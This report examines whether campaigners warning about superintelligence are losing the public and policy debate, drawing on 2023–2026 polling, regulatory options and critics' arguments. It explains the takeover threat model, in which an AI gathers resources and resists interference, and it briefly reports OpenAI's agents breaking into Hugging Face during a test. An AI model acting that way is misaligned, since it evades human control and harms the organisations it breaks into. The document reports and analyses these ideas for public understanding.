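# Are advocates of caution about superintelligence losing the public and policy argument?

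## The claim that the warnings are losing, and how to test it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are trying. For more than two decades, a loose movement of researchers and campaigners has warned that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, and has asked for the work to slow down or stop. In 2025, many commentators and some officials in the White House concluded that this movement was losing. Some meant that the warnings had turned out to be false, others that governments had stopped heeding them, and others that companies were building faster than ever regardless of what anyone believed.

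### What the advocates fear, and what they ask for

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he means an AI better than the best human at every mental task, a slightly stricter definition than most people use. An older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is even looser. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, noted that people use it for anything from a nearly omniscient machine to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right. Since September 2026, the White House has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which can cause confusion. When Meta's AI chief wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he did not mean the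 president's word for ordinary AI.

The argument for danger starts from the claim that more capable beings tend to displace less capable ones, as humans displaced the mastodon. Companies train a modern AI until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the result what the system will pursue in situations its training never covered. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told the public in September 2026 that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Fortune (2026) reported. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a system whose aims differed somewhat from its makers' would have a reason to gather resources and prevent interference. It would not need to be malicious. The stock example, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged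 AI-Commentary Cacophony*, is the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because paperclips are its goal. Engineers can repair ordinary software that misbehaves, but they might not be able to repair something that out-thinks them. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same, could leave them little time to try. The feared outcome, called existential risk, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

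The advocates of caution are people who accept some version of this argument and want development slowed, made conditional or banned. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most decorated scientists in the field, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist whose essays started much of the movement. Landau-Taylor traces the movement's growth through the Rationalists, who gathered around those essays, and the Effective Altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does most good. He lists the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and Pause AI among its organisations. Critics call the advocates "doomers", a word many of them dislike. The advocates first called their cause "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", but people with other worries adopted each name.

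Those other worries make it harder to judge whether the warnings about superintelligence are losing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the public debate as a battle among factions, some afraid of the distant future, some worried about deepfakes already in circulation, and some motivated by revenue. Hollywood unions oppose generative AI to protect jobs. Researchers in the "AI ethics" camp also favour regulation, but many regard AGI as science fiction that distracts from present harms. A law against deepfakes may please all these groups without addressing superintelligence.

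Advocates who agree about the danger disagree widely about what to do. At the modest end, some want the law to require every model to meet defined safety benchmarks. Others in the same coalition call that "safetywashing", because passing today's tests may reveal nothing about a far more capable successor. A larger group wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development (work on the most capable models) without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for pacing. Pause AI wants a temporary stop to training or deploying frontier models. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause and also for a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who goes furthest, would halt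 AI development until some future technology has made human researchers much smarter, and would confine large-scale computing to data centres under international supervision. Landau-Taylor could find nobody else who advocates that plan.

The two ends of the movement disagree about whether present methods offer any safe route to superintelligence. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no team using anything like modern techniques could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, audits and benchmarks make the approach to disaster more orderly but don't prevent it. Advocates who think the problem is hard but solvable will see the same audits as progress. The movement also splits over China: some members want export controls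 that keep Western countries ahead, while others want a treaty with Beijing. So the same policy can be a victory for some advocates and a defeat for others.

### The claim as people made it in 2025

The title of AllMind AI's *The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument* states the claim bluntly. The piece, an investors' digest of an article with the same title, reports Soares's complaint that commercial incentives were driving AI forward faster than safety research could follow. Part of this pressure came from products. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". Investment added to it, with companies putting money into data centres on a scale that Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* compared to several Manhattan Projects. Companies were also racing each other to build the most capable AI first, as were the United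 States and China. Advocates had foreseen this pressure. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, centres on an arms race between the two countries, according to the summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025).

Some advocates seemed to agree that they were losing. Soares told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, "We've run out of time". In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) found the movement drifting towards fatalism.

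The claim also came from the opposite direction. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing given how it had been promoted, and talk of an AI bubble spread. That same month, Fortune (2025) reported, White House AI adviser David Sacks said the "doomer narrative" was wrong and described AI as a tool that helps with the middle of a job while people handle the beginning and end. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

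These two strands are hard to reconcile, since in one AI was advancing too fast for anyone to heed the warnings and in the other it was advancing too slowly for the warnings to be true. Critics could draw on either, and "losing" covered both. The second strand was also fragile because it rested on one season's products. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) still summed up the public mood as "we moved on". Six months later, by September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models broke into another company during a test, and Bloomberg wrote that the advocates had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years but were now back in the foreground, according to the version published for Greek readers in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

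Advocates answered this argument in interviews for MIT Technology Review, which the interviewer excerpted in his newsletter, Obsolete. Most of the 20 people he interviewed, all of whom study or advocate AI safety, said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than before, and some were relieved. They said this did not weaken their case, which had never depended on a near date. Russell said it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, argued that AGI would still be an enormous matter if it arrived at any time in the next 30 years. This is a fair reply to Sacks and Krishnan, but it is more awkward for advocates who drew attention to the cause with early dates, as *AI 2027* did.

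### Four rival readings

People who believe the advocates are losing outright usually give a reason. The most detailed comes from Landau-Taylor, an industry analyst, who blames the movement's strategy. He argues that by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, the advocates inspired the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, and cofounded OpenAI within months. Anthropic's founders cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects lobbying to have the same result, because a government that comes to believe AI will decide humanity's future will fund it for military purposes rather than regulate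 it to a halt.

The history is strong evidence that the movement helped particular companies get started, but weaker evidence that AI would have come much later without those companies, since Landau-Taylor does not show what other founders and investors would have done. Gary Marcus, a scientist who thinks current systems are overrated, reached a similar verdict in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He holds that talk of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to national survival.

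Landau-Taylor also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle superintelligence less well if it arrived later. Supporters of delay can reply that it gives alignment research time to accumulate, but the strength of that reply depends on how much the research achieves. Commenters in LessWrong's discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disagreed about how much the previous ten years of it had achieved.

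Another reading is that the advocates are winning the public but failing to change policy. Ansari asked in November 2026 how many more of the industry's own engineers would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated it. Kokotajlo had told Obsolete a year earlier that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". Lichtenberg expresses the hopeful half of this view, writing that talk of extinction used to fall outside the Overton window, the range of positions a politician can safely hold, but that senators of both parties were taking it up by September 2026. The movement's opponents describe the same gap with satisfaction. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, published that month by the partisan newsletter The Dossier, says the advocates pushed too hard and provoked the president into demanding a faster pace. Yet a month later, The Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want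 to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* said the doomer story was dominating discussion in Washington. Both can be true if the story dominates discussion but doesn't lead to the policies the advocates want.

The third reading rests on a different gap, between what companies tell the public and what they do. Executives and researchers at the leading companies now use the movement's vocabulary. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found companies urging governments and rivals to impose a restraint they felt unable to exercise alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, replied in effect that both companies were racing anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares charge that even Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments when it cannot meet them. Marks more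 charitably attributes the companies' conduct to commercial pressure and the fear that a less responsible competitor would take their place. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but dared not do so alone would look much like one that was pretending. The Dossier suggests another motive, that the leaders want rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

Finally, some critics hold that the advocates deserve to lose because their argument is weak, though they attack different parts of it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, doubts that it would be all-powerful if they did. *What if superintelligence is just weak* replies to him that it need only be better than us. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to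 treating intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. The blogger Scott Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that the trend will at some point pass the human level.

Other critics distrust the context of the warnings more than the reasoning behind them. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of debate, so journalists treat a prediction of doom from an AI company as expertise and hardly examine it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI at the end of a line of predicted technological catastrophes, from nuclear war to overpopulation, that never happened. But it concedes that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning, which removes most of the comparison's force. The list also suffers from survivorship bias,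 since only a civilisation that survived could have compiled it.

This last reading differs in kind from the others, because a movement can win or lose whether or not its argument is good. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described how a belief can spread simply because people keep encountering it. True and false beliefs can spread equally well this way, so the popularity of the advocates' view cannot show whether they are right.

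### Four tests and a ladder

Four tests distinguish the remaining readings. Agreement is whether people, when asked, accept the warning or back a measure that follows from it. Priority is how much weight they give the issue against others, such as prices or health care. A person can sincerely agree that superintelligence is dangerous and never vote, donate or write to a politician because of it. Government action is whether states adopt rules that bind developers, and how much those rules require. Pace is whether frontier models arrive later than they otherwise would have. Verdicts on pace will always be the least certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the advocates had kept quiet.

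If the advocates are losing both the public and policy arguments, they should fail all four tests. If they have persuaded the public but not policymakers, they should pass on agreement and fail on government action. If they have changed only how companies talk, executives will sound like advocates while AI development continues at the same pace.

Government action needs a finer measure than yes or no, because a duty to publish a document and a ban on a technology are both "regulation". The ladder of measures runs from the weakest to the strongest:

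| Measure | What a developer has to do | What remains open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep a promise of its own making | Changing or dropping the promise |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans or report incidents, by law | Building whatever it has described |
| Mandatory audit | Let outside examiners check its models and controls | Going ahead after a bad report, unless the law attaches a penalty |
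| Licensing | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Going ahead once it has permission |
| Pause | Stop training or deploying frontier models for a time | Resuming when the pause ends |
| Ban | Refrain from building superintelligence, for good or until stated conditions hold | Building less capable AI |

One country can adopt any of these measures alone, or many can do so by treaty, but a pause in one country may simply move the work to another. Pacing has no separate row because governments could require it through licence conditions or companies could agree to it among themselves. When a company chooses to halt a training run, that counts as pacing, but it still ranks only as a voluntary act on the ladder.

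An invented case shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Suppose a country called Velmark is home to the world's two leading AI companies. Nearly every adult there tells pollsters that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, but at the next election they vote on rents and hospital waiting lists, and no candidate loses a seat over AI. Parliament wants to act, so it passes a law requiring both companies to publish a safety plan each year. The companies comply with long plans that are frank about the danger, and both chief executives give speeches calling for restraint. Each company still trains its next model on the date it had fixed before the law existed, because it believes the other will do the same. Velmark's advocates have passed the test of agreement about as well as anyone could, but they have failed the test of priority. They have reached the second rung of the ladder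 without changing the pace of AI development.

Now suppose that a drought cuts Velmark's electricity the following summer and both companies postpone their models by a year. Development has slowed, but the advocates did not contribute to the delay.

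## Opinion polls: what the public believes and wants

Agreement is the easiest of the four tests to apply, because pollsters have regularly asked Americans about the dangers of AI since 2023, but the answers are hard to interpret. Three national polls published within five weeks of each other in autumn 2026 put the share of Americans who fear for humanity's survival at 73%, 63% and 33%. An advocate could accurately quote the highest number and an opponent the lowest. Most of the gap comes from how the pollsters worded the question and which answers they counted. For the same reason, a trend is visible only where one pollster has repeated a question word for word.

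### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Such repeated questions are uncommon because most surveys on AI capture a single moment, which makes changes in opinion hard to track, according to Our World in Data. YouGov, an online polling company, has one of the few series on extinction. It asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults polled were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and to 36% at the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a figure of 37% for March 2025. Later that year, YouGov found that concern had started to rise again. Commentators who said in 2025 that the public had moved on were therefore describing a real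 decline, but one that was already ending.

The later rise came mostly from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

Reuters/Ipsos, which uses looser wording, found in October 2026 that 62% of voters agreed that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025.

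Other repeated questions measure the general mood about AI. Gallup and Bentley University ask each year whether AI does more harm than good, and the latest results are in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University asks about harm in people's daily lives, most recently in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also asks about regulation, and Quinnipiac University (2026) gives the trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys four months apart. Pew Research Center has asked about confidence in AI companies, and the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* summarises the 2026 results.

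| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Fell, then rose |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Rose, then flat |
| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | Rose slightly |
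| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | Flat, within sampling error |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | Flat, within sampling error |
| Pew | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% (April 2025) | 59% (2026) | Flat |

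Gallup's polls show the same pattern as YouGov's. Public wariness fell after 2023, the first year of widespread chatbot use, then returned to roughly its 2023 level by 2026.

The timing makes it harder to credit the change to the advocates. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's 11-point jump in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September poll followed that break-in and two weeks of public warnings from industry leaders, yet the figure hardly moved. Americans' views of AI in their daily lives had therefore mostly worsened before extinction was in the headlines. Worry about jobs may be one cause, since the share who told Gallup that AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% within a year.

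Annenberg's surveys are the best evidence on short-term change because 1,241 people answered both times. Of the views it tracked, only opposition to new data centres in people's own area shifted by more than chance could explain, rising from 49% to 61%. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes hostility to data centres and fear of extinction as two distinct channels of opposition to AI. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, but its results fit that description, since opposition to data centres grew while expectations of AI stayed about the same.

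### Why three polls gave 73%, 63% and 33%

Quinnipiac's number is the highest of the three from autumn. The middle one comes from a poll that Politico commissioned, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in detail. The lowest comes from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and The Pulse of NH's syndicated copy includes the method.

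| | Quinnipiac University | Politico | ABC News and the Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | How great the risk is of human extinction due to the growth of AI |
| Answers in the headline number | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | Almost certain (17%), significant risk (20%), moderate risk (26%) | High risk (33%) |
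| Headline number | 73% | 63% | 33% |
| Strongest answers only | 38% | 37% | 33% |
| Who answered | US adults | 2,064 US adults, online | US adults on a panel with randomly selected members; 2,545 took part, and half of them answered some questions |
| When | Results out 30 September 2026 | 13–15 September 2026 | 9–13 October 2026 |
| Who ran it | The university, with its schools of computing and business | Public First, a London firm, for Politico | Ipsos, for the two news organisations |

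The polls mostly agree in the fourth row, where the share of people who gave a strong answer differs by only five points, despite different samples, dates and wordings. Quinnipiac reached 73% by adding people who were "somewhat concerned", and Politico reached 63% by adding people who saw a "moderate" risk, while ABC's figure leaves out everyone who chose less than "high". About a third of Americans, or slightly more, see the end of humanity as a serious possibility, and another quarter to a third take it somewhat seriously.

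The remaining differences arise partly because the polls asked people to judge different things. A rational person can be very concerned about an improbable outcome if it is bad enough. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is moderate, but decline to call it "high" for Ipsos. She would then count towards Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% but not Ipsos's 33%, without having changed her mind. Calling extinction likely requires a stronger belief still. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in early summer, 27% said extinction was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

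Ipsos also asked people to rate several risks of AI. 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Someone who has just rated mass unemployment a high risk may be reluctant to give extinction the same rating, because it seems more remote. The published results don't show whether that happened.

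The polls' different dates probably made little difference. Public First interviewed people in the days just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out, and Ipsos followed four weeks later. Some fear may have faded in between, but the gap among strong answers is small enough not to need that explanation.

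Some of this concern may not be specific to AI. In March 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming one, and 41% were concerned. People also worry about older threats. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This finding is more awkward for the advocates, because their core argument is that a superintelligent system would act against human interests without anyone telling it to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans do also worry about models acting on their own to harm people. But many of those who tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity may be picturing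 a terrorist or a hostile government with a powerful tool. If so, measures that do nothing about superintelligence would satisfy them.

### How fast people want AI to go

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, a result that holds across several wordings of the question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February 2026, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the end of September found 64%, with 27% saying the pace was about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development, and six in ten said it was going too quickly, according to its article *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened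 by artificial intelligence*.

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting anyone to intervene, and news reports sometimes miss this distinction. For example, Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC had asked only about its speed.

Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full results of Quinnipiac's question about what US companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. More than three-quarters therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop. CBS News, which polled earlier in September, concluded that Americans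 want to slow development but not stop it. Pacing, the position of the largest group of advocates, is thus also the most popular position among the public.

The usual argument against caution is competition with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, but 81% put safety ahead of staying in front. Fox News asked voters to choose between the two in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten is probably an overestimate, because "careful" is an easy word to agree with. Still, AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half called competition with China a highly important goal for the government's AI policy, compared with about eight in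 ten for keeping AI under human control. Most Americans don't appear to think that competition with China justifies developing AI quickly.

### A pause, a ban or a set of rules

Support for stopping depends heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, and the AI Policy Institute, a group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Together with polls by Politico and Quinnipiac, these surveys provide five measures of support.

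| Pollster | The stop on offer | What people could choose instead | Share for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Nothing specific | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico | A pause, because AI is "good enough" | Continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% |
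| Quinnipiac University | A stop to powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, the current pace or a faster one | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% |

Support for a temporary ban depends on the alternative offered, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could accurately cite the AI Policy Institute's polling. Respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban, and the answers to its questions about data centres support that interpretation. A ban on local data centres had 57% support when the alternative was centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the centres came with safety requirements and job protections.

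The same survey also shows how much a question's format can raise apparent support for a proposal. When the institute asked people to agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed. That statement would forbid something close to what the temporary ban forbids, though its threshold is "smarter than humans" rather than "more powerful than today's". Respondents could agree without rejecting any other policy, because none was offered. The 84% who wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and the 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch, answered in the same format. These figures show that few people object to controlling AI, but they give little indication of which controls people would choose.

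Support for binding rules, by contrast, stays high when the wording changes. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59%, for having the federal government test top models for national-security risks, to 78%, for mandatory standards over no regulation. The no-regulation option was a weak alternative, since it left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and only 8% chose it. Stronger alternatives drew more support but still lost by wide margins. Voluntary government review got 22% against 65% for required review, and company-led standards got 24% against 62% for government-led standards.

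The polls place the typical American between supporting mandatory audits and supporting licensing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach, and nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. A drug company may not sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, so taking either answer literally would mean a licensing law. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's voters favoured preemption, in which a federal law would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress does. Coordination with allies on standards had 55% support, noticeably less than most domestic rules.

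The Future of Life Institute asked adults about superintelligence specifically, after giving them short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Of those surveyed, 64% said either that superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines two positions that the institute reported separately for expert-level AI, where 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% said never. Requiring scientists to agree that superhuman AI is safe and controllable would satisfy nearly every advocate of caution. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think no modern method can meet that condition, would treat it as a ban for the foreseeable future, while an optimist about safety research would treat it as permission to build once a demanding standard is met.

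The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and the AI Policy Institute designed its own questionnaire, so readers may reasonably suspect the wording of both. The AI Policy Institute points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got very similar results. This is evidence that its respondents resemble YouGov's, but not that the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same ones. It is more reassuring that organisations with no position to promote also found majorities for regulation. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, with 9% opposed. Annenberg found 68% saying the government had done too little, and two-thirds of respondents to the ABC poll, as reported by The Pulse of NH, said the federal government was not doing enough. Majority support for a pause is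 less certain, because the news organisation that asked about one found 48% in favour and the advocacy group found 64%.

### Trust in the companies and in government

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% have no trust in them at all and another 29% not much, while 3% have a lot. Gallup asked about businesses generally and found that 27% of Americans trust them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above 2023 and 2024 levels. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

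Many people find industry leaders more credible when they warn that AI might kill everyone than when they promise to prevent it. About half of Politico's respondents thought executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% agreed with critics who say executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

People have little faith in government regulation, though. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, a larger share than doubted the companies. Fox News found that 63% lacked faith in federal regulation, a figure that had barely changed since 2023. When ABC asked which party would handle AI better, 26% chose the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, but 49% trusted neither. A majority wants the government to regulate AI, although a majority also doubts that it can. These views are consistent if people think a poor regulator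 is better than none, or want scientists and outside examiners to do the work.

### Party, age and familiarity

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on the question. Early in 2026, Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gaps were much smaller in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, where 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted an off switch, and 82% and 77% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In late September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast". Different pollsters wrote the two questions, so part of the increase may be an artefact, but other September and October polls also found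 wide gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, and in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

President Trump had by then called the warnings a hoax, and Republicans may have taken their view from him. The polls cannot prove this, but they do show that Republicans still support regulation. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, and in October ABC's figure was 54%. Trump voters in the Politico poll favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, a far narrower margin than the 58% to 28% among Harris voters. A Republican politician who opposes all regulation of AI disagrees with most Republicans, though perhaps not with those who feel most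 strongly.

Results by age are less consistent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In other polls, younger people were more pessimistic. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 said "too fast", compared with 60% of people 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. In Gallup's polling, the share seeing more harm than good rose most in the youngest group, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

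The AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, and a young person may be excited by a tool that she thinks is bad for society. Its method may also have affected the result. It recruited from opt-in web panels of volunteers, and each age band included only a few hundred people. ABC's pollster and Annenberg use probability-based panels, inviting people chosen at random. Annenberg also found the young more negative, with 47% of those under 30 expecting a bad effect on the country, against 30% of those 65 and over. Where the results conflict, the random samples deserve more weight.

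Polls suggest that unfamiliarity does not fully explain fear of AI, so more use may not eliminate it. Annenberg found that 54% of people who never use AI expect it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, but 63% of heavy users still said the government had done too little to regulate it. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% of all adults, though people who say they know a great deal may be overestimating their knowledge.

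### Britain and Russia

Concern about AI has also grown in Britain, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026, after that month's warnings. YouGov also asked Britons a blunter question than it asked Americans. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asks whether that possibility is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", so people cannot register mild concern about something they consider far-fetched.

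In early November 2026, the research firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia, in an online poll, whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were mostly justified or mostly exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% called them justified and 31% exaggerated. Reuters/Ipsos found a close figure, 62%, among American voters on a loosely similar question about control. Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified, at 68% of those over 60 and 49% of those under 30, whereas most recent American polls show the reverse age pattern. Worry about losing control of AI is evidently not confined to the United States, where the leading companies and most of the advocates are based. However, a person who thinks the danger is remote could still have told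 the Russian pollsters that the fear of it is justified.

### How firm the answers are

Polls record considered opinions and quick guesses in the same way, but Annenberg's repeat interviews offer a rough way to tell them apart. Annenberg calculated how closely each person's answers in the summer matched those from four months before, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The result was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people use AI. So people's general opinion of AI is about as stable as their reports of how often they use it, and they are not making it up anew at each interview.

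Beliefs about superintelligence look less firm. In early October 2025, 49% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. Three weeks later, 61% of the 1,770 adults polled by Yahoo and YouGov thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", Android Central (2025) reported. The two shares add up to 110%, so unless the samples differed or opinion changed greatly in three weeks, at least a tenth of Americans would have given both answers. The Future of Life Institute had shown people definitions beforehand, which may have made superhuman AI seem more plausible. If two or three sentences of explanation can have that effect, many people have not settled what they think.

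Jain's headline refers to another kind of shallowness, since almost all the voters who said extinction was likely did not list AI among their top issues. An ordinary poll records only what people think on the day, so randomised experiments are needed to measure how much hearing a case for or against the danger would change their minds.

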